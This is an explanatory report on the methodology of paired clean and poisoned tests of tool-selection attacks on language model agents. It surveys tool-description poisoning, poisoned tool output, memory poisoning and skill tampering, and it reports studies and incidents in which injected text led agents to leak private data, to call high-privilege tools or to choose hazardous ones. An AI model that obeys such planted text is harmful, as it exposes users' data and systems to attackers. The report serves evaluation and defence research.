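# Paired clean and poisoned tests of whether language model agents select an attacker's tool

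## What does it mean for an agent to select an attacker's tool?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a calendar or a database query, and reading what they return. Many of these tools come from strangers, and the model chooses among them by reading short texts their publishers wrote. An attacker who controls some of that text may be able to steer the agent towards their own tool. A paired clean and poisoned test measures how often this works. The tester gives the agent the same task in a pair of runs, one under ordinary conditions (the clean run) and one with the attacker's alteration (the poisoned run), and records whether the agent called the attacker's tool in each.

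### From a request to a call

An agent starts with a user's request and a list of tools. The tool metadata for each entry consists of a name, a description in ordinary language, and a parameter schema that specifies the tool's arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for Claude developers, the model never runs anything. It outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and the application runs the code. The application then adds the result to the conversation, and the model either calls another tool or answers. The model receives the schema and the result but never the code, so when it chooses a tool, it can't distinguish a real currency converter from a tool that is only described as one.

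Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets outside servers offer tools to an agent. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, calls it the de facto standard for this purpose. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released its July revision. The application asks each connected server for its tools and merges them into one registry for the model (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*), so an attacker's tool can appear on the same list as tools from other servers. The part of the specification that covers tool calls leaves the choice of tool to the model, though a person should always be able to deny a call (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

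When the list of tools is long, there is often a retrieval step before the choice. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this process formally. A retriever turns the request and every tool's document into vectors, measures how similar each document is to the request, and keeps the *k* most similar. The model then chooses only from those *k*. In slides on the same work, Shi and colleagues give the example of a request for a New Year's gift under $80 with at least 4.5 stars. The retriever returns a gift-suggestion tool, a product search tool and a product comparison tool, and the model selects the product search tool.

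Commercial products now work this way too. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* searches tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions, and returns up to five tools by default. Anthropic's stated reasons are that tool definitions take up space and that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. The search is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents, with some exceptions.

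When an agent does not call the attacker's tool, either the model saw the tool and did not choose it, or the search never returned the tool and the model could not choose it. The yes-or-no outcome is the same in both cases. A tester can tell them apart by logging the shortened list of tools, which takes almost no effort.

### Where the attacker's text gets in

The most obvious place for an attacker's text is the tool metadata. In Shi and colleagues' set-up, the attacker publishes one tool on an open platform and controls only its name and description, without knowing how users will word their requests or which other tools are in the library. Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not validate descriptions, and that the schema has its own description fields, which can hold any text. A check at installation is not enough, because a server can change a description after the user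 has approved the tool.

Attackers can also influence an agent through tool output. An agent uses legitimate tools to read web pages, files and database records, any of which may contain text that an attacker wrote. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one such file through a repository tool, and the file's contents redirected the assistant to a second tool, which it used to leak private data.

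An agent may also store what it reads. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning through agent memory, the attacker controls only the text that one external tool call returns. That text becomes part of the session's record, the memory system may write it to storage when the session ends, and a later session may retrieve it. The call that the tester is looking for can therefore happen in a later session than the one in which the poisoned text arrived.

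In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attack the agent's memory. They filled each scenario's memory store with 300 benign records of successful runs, then added three of their own. Some attackers in their study write to the store directly, while others talk to the agent as ordinary users and let it memorise what they said. In both cases, a memory module may summarise or rewrite each record before storing it, so what the agent later retrieves may not match what the attacker wrote.

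An installable skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user adds to an agent to help it do a certain kind of job. A sentence in those instructions about which tool to use can influence the agent's choice much as a tool description can.

What "clean" and "poisoned" mean depends on the route:

| Where the text enters | Clean run | Poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool metadata | The attacker's tool has an ordinary description | The same tool has the attacker's description |
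| Tool output | An earlier tool returns its ordinary result | The same tool returns a result that includes the attacker's text |
| Stored memory | The store holds ordinary records only | The same store also holds the attacker's records |
| Installable skill | The skill has its ordinary instructions | The same skill has the attacker's changes |

The metadata row leaves out a common alternative, in which the clean list does not contain the attacker's tool. The agent then cannot call that tool in the clean run, which limits what the run can show.

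### A task with three tools

Suppose a user asks, "When does the public library in Bergen open on Saturday?" The agent has three tools, and an attacker controls the one called `city_guide`.

| Tool | Description in the clean run | Description in the poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | Searches the web and returns titles and extracts. | The same |
| `place_lookup` | Returns the address, phone number and opening hours of a named place. | The same |
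| `city_guide` (attacker's) | Returns facts about places in a city, including opening hours. | Returns facts about places in a city, including opening hours. The favourite of happy travellers everywhere. |

The poisoned run differs from the clean run by one extra sentence. The request, the model, its settings, the other two tools and the order of the list stay the same. If the agent calls `place_lookup` in the clean run and `city_guide` in the poisoned one, this is a small piece of evidence that the extra sentence affected its choice.

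But `city_guide` is a sensible tool for this request even without the text about happy travellers, and an agent might well call it in both runs. An attack success rate is calculated from poisoned runs only, so it would include that call as a successful attack.

### Selection, steering and harm

"The attack worked" can mean that the agent called the attacker's tool, that text in the attacker's tool made the agent misuse a legitimate tool, or that a call did damage. These events overlap less than one might expect.

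Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, studied what they call implicit tool poisoning, in which the attacker's tool steers the agent without being selected. The tool is on the agent's list, but ideally the agent never calls it. The tool's description alone leads the agent to call a legitimate tool with high privileges. In their example, a user asks to read a file, and the agent calls a file-writing tool instead. A monitor that watches for calls to suspicious tools would miss this attack because the agent calls a legitimate one.

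Li and colleagues sorted the agents' responses into four groups. An attack succeeded if the agent called the legitimate tool that the attacker was targeting. The other responses were labeled "Ignored" if the agent used the tool it would have used anyway, "Direct" if it called the attacker's own tool, and "Others" if it called something else or refused. Li and colleagues count a direct call as a failed attack, but in a test of attacker-tool selection it is the only response that counts as selecting the attacker's tool.

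The difference is large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With o1-mini as the agent, the attack of Li and colleagues succeeded in 82.9% of valid responses, and the agent called the attacker's tool in 6.8%. With Qwen3-235b, its reasoning mode switched off, the attack succeeded in only 16.5%, while the agent called the attacker's tool in 53.7%. So o1-mini looks far more vulnerable on one measure and far less on the other. (Neither model is current, the researchers ran each setting once, and they had tuned the descriptions to trigger the legitimate tool, so the numbers are no guide to which model is safer in general.)

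Selecting an attacker's tool is also different from causing harm. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker cannot change the tool list, but the agent ends up choosing a hazardous legitimate tool, such as one that shuts down a server when the careful step would have been to read its logs. That choice could do real damage even though the system contains no attacker's tool. In the Bergen example, the attacker's tool, `city_guide`, might only return the correct opening hours. Whether a call causes harm depends on the tool's code, the agent's permissions, and whether a person stops the call in time.

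The outcome used from here on is attacker-tool selection, which means whether the agent calls the attacker's tool in a run. A tester can determine this from a log by matching the tool's identity, without judging intentions or damage. However, an agent could never call the attacker's tool in any run and still be vulnerable to the attack that Li and colleagues describe.

### Scoring a run yes or no

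Write *Y* = 1 for a run in which the agent calls the attacker's tool and *Y* = 0 for a run in which it does not. Each pair gives two such values. This seems to need no further explanation until one looks at actual logs. Here are five things that could happen with the Bergen request, scored under three reasonable rules:

| What happens in the run | First call requested | Any call requested | Any call executed |
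|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `place_lookup` and answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `place_lookup` returns an error; the agent then calls `city_guide`, which runs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent requests `city_guide`; the user denies the call, and the run ends | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent asks which branch the user means, and the run ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The connection fails before the agent does anything | missing | missing | missing |

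The tester has to choose a rule for what counts as selection before the first run, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can unintentionally favor the rule that gives the more interesting result.

Counting only the first call isolates the agent's initial preference, which suits a test of metadata. But the event in the second row is fairly ordinary. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications should pass a tool's execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry, and it may well retry with another tool.

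The first-call rule is wrong for poisoned tool output. The attacker's text arrives only after a call, so the model has the same input in the clean and poisoned runs when it makes its first call. "First" is also ambiguous when the model requests several tools in one response, as Claude can, or when it first calls the search tool that shortens the tool list.

A test can count requested or executed calls because the model requests a call and the application carries it out. A request may never be executed, because the user denies it or the server is down. In MCP, a server may also reply that it needs more input, and the call then completes only once the application sends it again with the answers. Counting requests measures what the model chose, while counting executions measures the whole product, including the approval prompt. Requests are probably the better unit for studying selection, since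 an outage on the attacker's server has nothing to do with the model's preference.

With either rule, the log needs to record both the server and the tool's name. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and it may be that only one of those tools belongs to the attacker.

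If the agent asks a clarifying question and the run ends there, the result is a "no" because the agent has called no tool. If the tester wants the run to continue, they should script the reply in advance and use the same one in both the clean and poisoned runs. Some experiments don't allow the agent to ask questions. For example, the prompt that Shi and colleagues show for the selection step requires the model to choose exactly one tool and output only its name. This makes scoring easy but forces a choice where a deployed agent could have asked a question or used no tool.

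Failed runs need the most care. A refusal is not a failure in this sense: the agent reached a decision, the decision did not include the attacker's tool, and *Y* = 0. A run that breaks off before the agent has had a chance to choose is missing data, and scoring it 0 would credit the agent with a resistance it never showed. (If the agent had already requested the attacker's tool before the crash, the any-call rule gives a 1 regardless.)

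Li and colleagues leave invalid responses out of their denominator, which is defensible for a rate. In a paired test, however, dropping one run makes its partner unusable. Worse, the attacker's text may cause some failures, for instance by leading the model to produce malformed output, and then the missing pairs are not a random sample of the tasks. The tester should decide beforehand whether to repeat failed runs, apply the same rule to clean and poisoned runs, and report how many failures occurred in each.

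Unless otherwise noted, the rest of this report uses the definition in the table's middle column, where *Y* = 1 if the agent requests the attacker's tool at any point in the run, whether or not the application carries out the call.

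## Why is an attack success rate not enough?

The simplest summary of a test is the attack success rate, which is the share of poisoned runs in which the attacker achieves their aim, without subtracting the corresponding share of clean runs. If the agent calls the attacker's tool in 35 of 100 poisoned runs, the attack success rate is 35%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use such rates to claim that one model is safer than another, that a defence helped, or that one attack beats another.

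The 35 runs are a mixture. In some of them the agent chose the attacker's tool because of the altered text. In others it would have made the same choice anyway, as it might with `city_guide` in the Bergen example. The clean runs show how common such choices are. The rate at which the agent calls the attacker's tool in clean runs is the base rate, and the meaning of 35% depends heavily on it:

| Selection in poisoned runs | Selection in clean runs (base rate) | Difference |
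|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 35 points |
| 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| 35% | 30% | 5 points |

In the first row, the altered text accounts for all of the selections. In the last row, an agent that never saw the altered text would call the tool nearly as often, so anyone who credits the text with all 35% overstates its effect by a factor of seven. (The differences are net figures, because altered text can also put an agent off a tool that it would otherwise have called.)

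### What base rate should one expect?

When five tools can all do the job, 20% seems a reasonable guess for how often a model will pick each one. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with no attacker involved. They used ten groups of five interchangeable services, for jobs such as weather forecasting and translation, with 100 requests per group. Models tend to favour tools near the top of a list, so the researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

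The models' choices were far from even. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the unevenness as the share of calls that would have to move to another tool for each of the five to receive 20%. This is ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/5|, where *P*ᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool *i*. Averaged over the ten groups, it ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model would reach 37%, for example, if it sent 57% of its calls to one tool and just under 11% to each of the other four. All the models concentrated on a single tool for geocoding, which turns an address into coordinates, but spread their calls more evenly when identifying languages. An attacker's tool could therefore start with a share well below or well above 20%, depending on the model and the kind of task.

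All the tools in that benchmark could do the job, but agents also choose tools that are wrong for the job when nobody has attacked them. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted "canary tools", which are copies of real tools with one property changed to make them a bad choice. One kind returns stale data, another requires a key that the agent doesn't have, and another covers only a single city. They gave eight models 120 tasks under three conditions (no canaries, canaries of the types assigned to the task, and canaries of all six types) and ran each combination three times, for 8,640 runs.

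Their main measure is the share of a run's tool calls that go to canaries, averaged over runs. With the assigned types present, it ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. Attacker-tool selection is instead a yes or no for the whole run, so the number of runs with at least one canary call is a closer comparison. Out of 360 runs per model, that number was 11 for Opus 4.8 (3%), 110 for GPT-5.2 (31%), 155 for GPT-4.1 (43%) and 162 for Llama 3.1 8B (45%). In one of these runs, GPT-4.1 had to convert 5 miles to kilometres and chose a copy of the unit converter that advertised research-grade accuracy over the ordinary one.

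These figures are not base rates for an ordinary tool, since Anand and Chattaraj designed the canaries to tempt. The kind that most often caught the stronger models makes inflated claims about itself, much as an attacker's description might. When the researchers toned down the wording, GPT-4.1 still called a canary of that kind in 49% of the runs that contained one, compared with 58% before. (The softer wording still hinted at extra precision, so some of the lure remained.)

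Attack success rates can rank models in the wrong order of vulnerability when the models differ in how often they choose the tool with a plain description. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B chooses an attacker's tool in 45% of runs, whether the tool's description is plain or poisoned, while Opus 4.8 chooses it in 3% of clean runs and 30% of poisoned runs. Llama has the higher attack success rate, but the attacker's text raised only Opus's selection rate, by 27 percentage points.

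In the condition without canaries, the rate of canary calls had to be zero because there were no canaries on the list to call. Anand and Chattaraj also report this zero for every model, and they take it as confirmation that the canaries are the only source of trapped calls. Zeros of this kind also appear in research on deliberate attacks.

### How four studies count

Shi and colleagues tested their attack, ToolHijacker, on eight models and two collections of tools, with seven target tasks per collection and 100 phrasings of each task. They report both the attack success rate and the agent's accuracy without an attack, meaning how often it picked an appropriate tool from the untouched library. With GPT-4o as the agent, accuracy on the smaller collection was 100%, and one version of the attack succeeded in 96.4% of requests. On the larger collection, which has 9,650 ordinary tools, accuracy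 was 98.1% and the attack success rate was 85.1%.

The accuracy figures show that the agent worked properly before the attack, but they don't provide a base rate for the attacker's tool, because the untouched library doesn't contain it. The closest substitute is an experiment with GPT-4o on a single task. The attacker's description has two parts, one to get the tool through the retrieval step and one to make the model choose it. With both parts, the model chose the tool in 99% and 95% of requests under the two versions of the attack, respectively. With only the retrieval part, which mostly describes what the tool does, the tool still reached the shortlist every time, but the model chose it in only 5% and 0% of requests. Nearly all of the success on that task therefore came from the second part. However, the experiment covers only one of fourteen tasks, and the retrieval part is not quite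 an ordinary description, because the attacker wrote it to match the requests they expected.

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, did measure a base rate. Their attacker rewrites the name and description of an existing tool over up to ten rounds and uses the tool's selection rate as feedback. The experiment covers six models and ten kinds of task, with five competing tools for each kind and 100 requests per tool. For every tool, the researchers recorded an original selection rate, with the text untouched, and a best selection rate, the highest from any round. On average, selection rose from 20.2% to 81.6% on DeepSeek and from 19.8% to 34.0% on Llama 3.1, with the other four models in between. (Taking the best of several rounds flatters the attack somewhat.)

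We can learn very little about the agents from the original average of about 20%. If an agent picks one of five tools, the five selection rates add up to about 100% and average about 20%, however lopsided the choices are. An agent that always picked the same tool would have rates of 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The comparison for each individual tool is more informative.

Sneh and colleagues allow for these different starting points with a "normalised improvement", the gain divided by the room for gain:

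(best rate − original rate) / (100 − original rate)

A tool whose selection rate rises from 0% to 50% and one whose rate rises from 70% to 85% both score 0.5. This scoring keeps popular tools from looking resistant just because their rates have little room to rise. But it doesn't show that the attacker gained 50 extra calls per hundred requests in the first case and 15 in the second.

One of their defence experiments shows why a base rate is needed. The researchers first appended a fixed promotional text to each tool's description, which worked better than the round-by-round rewriting on five of the six models. They then had the model paraphrase all the descriptions in neutral language before choosing a tool. With this defence, Llama 3.1 selected the promoted tools 20.4% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite selected them 21.3% of the time. With no attack and no defence, the averages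 were 19.8% and 18.8%, so the paraphrasing had removed almost all of the advantage from the promotional text. Without these base rates, a reader might conclude that one attack in five still got through.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,348 test cases on 45 real MCP servers and ran them on 20 agent settings, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. They sorted the valid responses much as Li and colleagues did. An attack succeeds if the agent misuses a legitimate tool, and it fails if the agent ignores the poisoned text, calls the poisoned tool or refuses.

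The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini. Calls to the poisoned tool made up 18.9% of the failures. So the 36.5% measures a different event from the selection rates in ToolHijacker and ToolTweak, and the three rates would not be comparable even if they all had clean runs, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

MCP-TDP is a benchmark from May 2026. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran its 32 cases five times on each of eight models, for 160 runs per model. After each run, they searched the sandbox for evidence of the attack, such as a new file or a record of data leaving the machine. Average attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The decimals are somewhat doubtful because five of the six risk categories contain a success rate of 0.98, which takes at least 40 runs per category to produce. Those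 five categories would need at least 200 runs per model, more than the 160 each model had across all six.

Liu and colleagues do not report clean runs either. The "Baseline ASR" column in one of their tables gives the attack success rate for poisoned descriptions without a protective filter, not a rate for clean descriptions.

Their choice to count harmful side effects instead of tool calls avoids one serious problem. In some of their cases, the attacker alters the description of a tool the agent already relies on, such as a file reader. An agent with a file to read would call that tool in a clean run too, because it is the right tool for the request. Counting calls would therefore give a high "success rate" even without poisoning.

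| Study | What counts as success | What the researchers measured without an attack | Clean comparison for the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (ToolHijacker) | The agent selects the attacker's tool | How often the agent chose an appropriate tool, with the attacker's tool absent | None |
| Sneh and colleagues (ToolTweak) | The agent selects the promoted tool more often than before | How often the agent chose the same tool with its original text | Per tool |
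| Wang and colleagues (MCPTox) | The agent misuses a legitimate tool | Nothing | None |
| Liu and colleagues (MCP-TDP) | The sandbox shows a harmful side effect | Nothing | None |

None of the four papers reports both a clean and a poisoned result for each request. Sneh and colleagues appear to have used the same requests before and after the rewriting, so their logs might allow a per-request comparison, but they publish only rates.

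Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) raise a different objection in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*. They argue that an attack success rate describes one fixed attack, while a real attacker watches what the agent does and adapts. They simulate an attacker who revises the planted tools over several rounds, and compute a lower bound on the agent's accuracy against it. Under some of their attacks, performance fell by more than 60% on average compared with clean conditions. But accuracy also falls when the agent refuses to act or picks some other wrong tool, so the drop can't be used to estimate how often the agent selects the attacker's tool.

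### Different tasks, different rates

A tester who has only poisoned runs might be tempted to borrow a clean rate from another benchmark, or to run the clean condition on whatever tasks are at hand. This can create a difference out of nothing. Suppose that an agent calls the attacker's tool in 50% of weather tasks and 10% of calendar tasks, and that the poison has no effect on either:

| Task set | Weather tasks | Calendar tasks | Overall selection rate |
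|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 80 | (10 + 8) / 100 = 18% |
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | (40 + 10% of 20) / 100 = 42% |

The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a difference between the sets besides the poison also affects the outcome. Confounding can also hide a real attack. Suppose the mixes were swapped, so that the clean set had 80 weather tasks and the poisoned set had 20, and the poison raised the selection rate by 24 points for both kinds of task. Both sets would then have a selection rate of 42%, and the attack would seem to have no effect.

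Larger samples don't help. With 10,000 tasks in each set and the same two mixes, the tester would only be more certain of the wrong answer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical study comparing three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. For attacks on language models, they treat the distribution of the attacker's goals as part of what a success rate measures, alongside the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack. Their worked examples concern jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests. The same reasoning applies to tools, so two selection rates that average over different kinds of task estimate different quantities.

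Discarding failed runs can shift the mix too, if the poisoned text causes more failures on calendar tasks than on weather tasks.

Assigning tasks to the clean and poisoned sets at random prevents systematic differences in the mix of tasks, but in a small test the mixes can still differ by chance. Running every task in both conditions makes the mixes identical, as long as each task has both results, and usually makes the estimate more precise.

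### When the plain rate is the right number

The attack success rate is still useful when the event it counts could not happen without the poison. In one group of cases from Wang and colleagues, the poisoned description includes an instruction to change the recipient of an email to an address the attacker controls. An agent that has never seen the address cannot send email to it, so every such email in a poisoned run is due to the poison. The clean rate is zero, and subtracting it would change nothing.

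ToolHijacker's baseline of zero is also valid for measuring the effect of adding the tool. A company that runs an agent may want to know what would happen if someone published this tool tomorrow. The tool isn't in today's registry, so the agent's current rate of selecting it is zero, and the attack success rate measures the whole effect of publishing it. A researcher who wants to know how much the description's wording contributed would need a different measure, because a plainly described tool might also have attracted some calls.

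An operator may reasonably care about the total selection rate even when the base rate is well above zero. If the tool's code steals data, it does so on every call, including those the tool would have received with a plain description. The base rate matters for choosing a remedy. If agents select the tool in 35% of poisoned runs and 30% of clean ones, a filter that removes all the persuasive language would lower the rate by only about 5 points, while keeping unknown publishers out of the registry would lower it to zero.

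## How is a matched clean and poisoned pair built?

To build a pair, the tester keeps the task, system prompt, model version, decoding settings, tool order and starting state the same, and changes only the attacker's text. After confirming from the log that the change reached the model, the tester runs both versions and scores them by the same rule. Most problems occur when nobody notices that something meant to stay the same has changed, or that something meant to change has not.

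### Keeping everything else the same

The user's request and the system prompt, which contains the application's standing instructions to the model, must be identical word for word in both runs. A configuration file is poor evidence that two runs used the same system prompt. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, collected about 23,000 agent runs per model with a published pipeline that names four system prompts. The configuration file defines only the default prompt, and the test environment silently uses the default for any undefined name, so every run used the same prompt. That was harmless here, but a similar fallback could give two runs different prompts.

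Model versions are harder to hold still. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, and a tester usually can't demand the exact version used last month. If all the clean runs take place in March and all the poisoned ones in April, an update in between will look like an effect of the poison. Running both halves of each pair close together, in random order, mostly avoids this. The decoding settings should match too, above all the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's output. (Even with identical settings, an agent may choose differently when it repeats the same run.)

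Blankenstein and colleagues found that models favour tools near the top of a list, so the order of the tools matters. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 544 scenarios, each with three standard tools and three needlessly powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The benchmark they used originally shuffled the tools without a fixed seed, so the order could change from run to run. Parkinson and colleagues fixed one seed per scenario and recorded the order, so every model saw the same list under every condition. They also ran each hosted model through a single provider.

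Shuffling the tools between tasks, while keeping their order fixed within each pair, also varies the position of the attacker's tool. If that tool came first in every task, the result would apply only to tools at the top of the list.

Both runs in a pair should start from fresh copies of the same files, accounts and memory. Otherwise, a note that the agent saves during the poisoned run would carry over into a later clean run and contaminate it.

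### Four versions of the clean run

"Change only the attacker's text" leaves open what goes in its place. There are four common choices, shown here for the attacker's tool from the Bergen example, `city_guide`:

| Clean version | What the clean run contains | What the pair measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absent tool | Only `web_search` and `place_lookup` | The effect of adding this tool with this wording |
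| Plain metadata | `city_guide` with its ordinary description | The effect of the extra sentence |
| Harmless text | `city_guide` with its ordinary description and "This entry was edited in March." | The effect of what the extra sentence says, beyond there being an extra sentence |
| Benign scene | An honest publisher's city tool with its own description and results, and ordinary memory | The difference between an attacked system and an ordinary one |

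The benign scene is useful for testing a whole product or a defence, where the tester wants to know whether the system copes with attacks and still works without them.

The price of a benign scene is that several things change at once. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, built a benchmark of tools that behave well while the agent tries them out and turn harmful only when the agent's final call meets a hidden condition. Each malicious episode has a safe control with the same task and the same outward interface. In one example, the malicious final call exports data with a cross-check switched off, while the safe call leaves the check on and exports nothing. A defence that tells these episodes apart is useful, but the comparison can't show which of the differences it relied on. (The benchmark scores the risk of the agent's final action and does not record which tool the agent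 prefers.)

Yan and colleagues had two people audit 1,753 draft pairs, checking among other things whether the change was minimal and whether anything revealed the label. Both auditors kept 1,496 pairs, both rejected 164, and they disagreed on 93. Even with a careful procedure, at least one auditor rejected about one pair in seven, which is a good reason to read a sample of pairs before running any tests.

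### Why an absent tool makes *c* zero

Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the agent calls the attacker's tool only in the poisoned run, and *c* the number in which it calls the tool only in the clean run. Over *n* pairs, the paired difference is the poisoned selection rate minus the clean selection rate, which equals (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Pairs in which the agent calls the tool in both runs raise both rates equally, so they cancel out.

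When the clean list doesn't contain the attacker's tool, no pair can count towards *c*, whatever the model is like, and no pair can have a call in both runs either. Suppose an agent calls the attacker's tool in 35 of 100 poisoned runs and would call a plainly described version of it in 15 of 100 clean runs. The same poisoned runs then give different results depending on the clean version:

| Clean version | Called in both runs | Only poisoned (*b*) | Only clean (*c*) | Neither | Paired difference |
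|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent tool | 0 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 points |
| Plain metadata | 12 | 23 | 3 | 62 | 20 points |

If the clean run leaves out the attacker's tool, the paired difference equals the attack success rate. It does not isolate the effect of the poisoned wording, because the 12 tasks in which the agent would have called the tool anyway count as successes for the attack, and the 3 tasks in which the poisoned wording stopped the agent from calling it are not counted.

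A significance test makes the problem worse. The usual test for such pairs starts by assuming that a pair with two different outcomes is equally likely to count towards *b* or *c*. That assumption is false when the clean run lacks the tool, because *c* must then be zero. Six calls to the attacker's tool, in any number of poisoned runs, would give *b* = 6 and *c* = 0. Six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only about 3% of the time, so the result would count as significant at the usual 5% level, even if the description contained no persuasion and the tool were simply good for the job. The test shows only that the agent sometimes calls the tool when it is available.

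Removing a tool can also move the remaining tools up a place, and if a retriever fills a shortlist of fixed length, another tool takes the empty slot.

### Harmless text of the same length and form

If the clean version uses plain metadata, the poisoned description differs from it in length, and perhaps formatting, as well as in what it claims. An agent may then select the attacker's tool because its description is longer, in which case any additional sentence would have worked.

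The experiment by Parkinson and colleagues shows how much this can matter, though it involved no attacker. They tested whether agents would avoid needlessly powerful tools if each tool's description ended with a note on its privilege, meaning how much authority the tool carries. Their main measure was the share of scenarios in which the agent called a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones. The control notes had the same format and length but gave a typical response time. In both conditions, they also added one sentence to the system prompt to explain the notes.

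For DeepSeek-v3.2, the share was 18.6% with no notes, 5.7% with privilege notes and 30.7% with response times, the irrelevant notes used as a matched control. Privilege notes therefore lowered the share by 12.9 points compared with plain descriptions and by 25.0 points compared with the matched control. The irrelevant notes raised the share, apparently because they made DeepSeek more likely to call a tool. The proportion of scenarios in which it called none fell from 32.7% to 12.3%. The irrelevant notes also raised the share by 5.7 points on Qwen3-8B. For the other six models, the change was not statistically significant after Parkinson and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

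"Neutral" text may therefore not be neutral, so a tester who has the budget should run both the plain and harmless-text versions and compare them. Using many harmless sentences also helps, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one.

Kale and Vishwanath used pools of 80 harmless sentences. They studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag when the agent has just read an attacker's instructions. Their data come from AgentDojo, a simulated set of banking, office, Slack and travel applications. For each attack they built versions of the same moment in the same task that separate the attacker's request from its packaging:

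| | Attacker's request | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| **Formatted as a message from the user** | The real attack | A look-alike, for instance a notice that a meeting has moved |
| **Plain text** | The request without its formatting | An ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop |

A further version, the clean twin, has no inserted text at all.

Probes trained without these controls appeared to do very well on the standard evaluation. But on new tasks in applications they had been trained on, they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes across six models. They had largely learned to recognise the formatting and the stage of the conversation. After Kale and Vishwanath added such controls to the training data and switched to a different classifier, the figures fell to 17% and 11%. Most of that improvement came from the change in training data.

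A classifier given only seven numbers describing length and position, such as how many messages had gone by and how long the latest tool output was, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing.) Its AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins, and to between 0.59 and 0.65 against look-alikes. These results are for detectors, and an agent choosing a tool might respond to quite different features. But if a test of agents has only plain clean runs to compare with the poisoned ones, length or position could likewise explain the difference it finds.

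In tests of memory, neutral memories serve the same purpose as harmless text. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which examines how stored memories alter the arguments of tool calls, uses both an agent with no memory and an agent with neutral memories as controls. It matches each of five calls made with biased memories and five made with neutral ones to a call made with none. A tester can then subtract the effect of merely having something in memory.

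### Did the change reach the model?

If an attack never reaches the model, the test records zero successful attacks, which can look like perfect resistance. Leong (2026) describes such a case in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. The attacks in that study plant a rule in an agent's memory that later leads it to email an outsider. In harmless sessions, one model looked up a stored fact before sending an email 88.3% of the time. That rate was 6.7% when the experiment put the attacker's rule directly in the model's context instead of delivering it through memory. Leong first interpreted low rates like this to mean that the agent could have fetched the rule from memory but chose not to because it had already seen it.

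The sessions also differed in their memory stores. The store in the attacked sessions never held the rule, so the agent had nothing to retrieve. In a follow-up, Leong kept the context and the triggering request fixed and varied only the store. The model retrieved the rule in 108 of 108 sessions when the store held it and in 0 of 108 when it did not. GPT-4.1 gave the same counts. The agent had consulted its memory in every session, and a few times it requested nonexistent entries under names it had made up from the attacker's rule. Leong withdrew the earlier interpretation.

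In another of Leong's experiments, the plan called for 36 scenarios that differed in three settings, but the code that wrote the poisoned record used only two of those settings. The 36 scenarios therefore contained only 12 distinct attacker texts, and counting them as 36 made the evidence look about three times as broad as it was.

A tester can fix both problems by saving the complete request that the application sends to the model in the clean and poisoned versions and comparing the two line by line. They should differ only where intended. For poisoned memory, the tester should also inspect the store, since a memory module may have rewritten or dropped the record. Kale and Vishwanath applied a strict form of this check to their rewritten prompts. Before swapping in new text, they rebuilt the original prompt and compared it with the recorded one token by token (tokens are the word fragments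 a model reads). They kept an item only if the two matched exactly.

Clean runs need the check as well. If a wiring fault disconnects the ordinary memory store in the clean run, the test compares an agent that has a memory with one that has none, and the tester wrongly attributes the difference to the poison.

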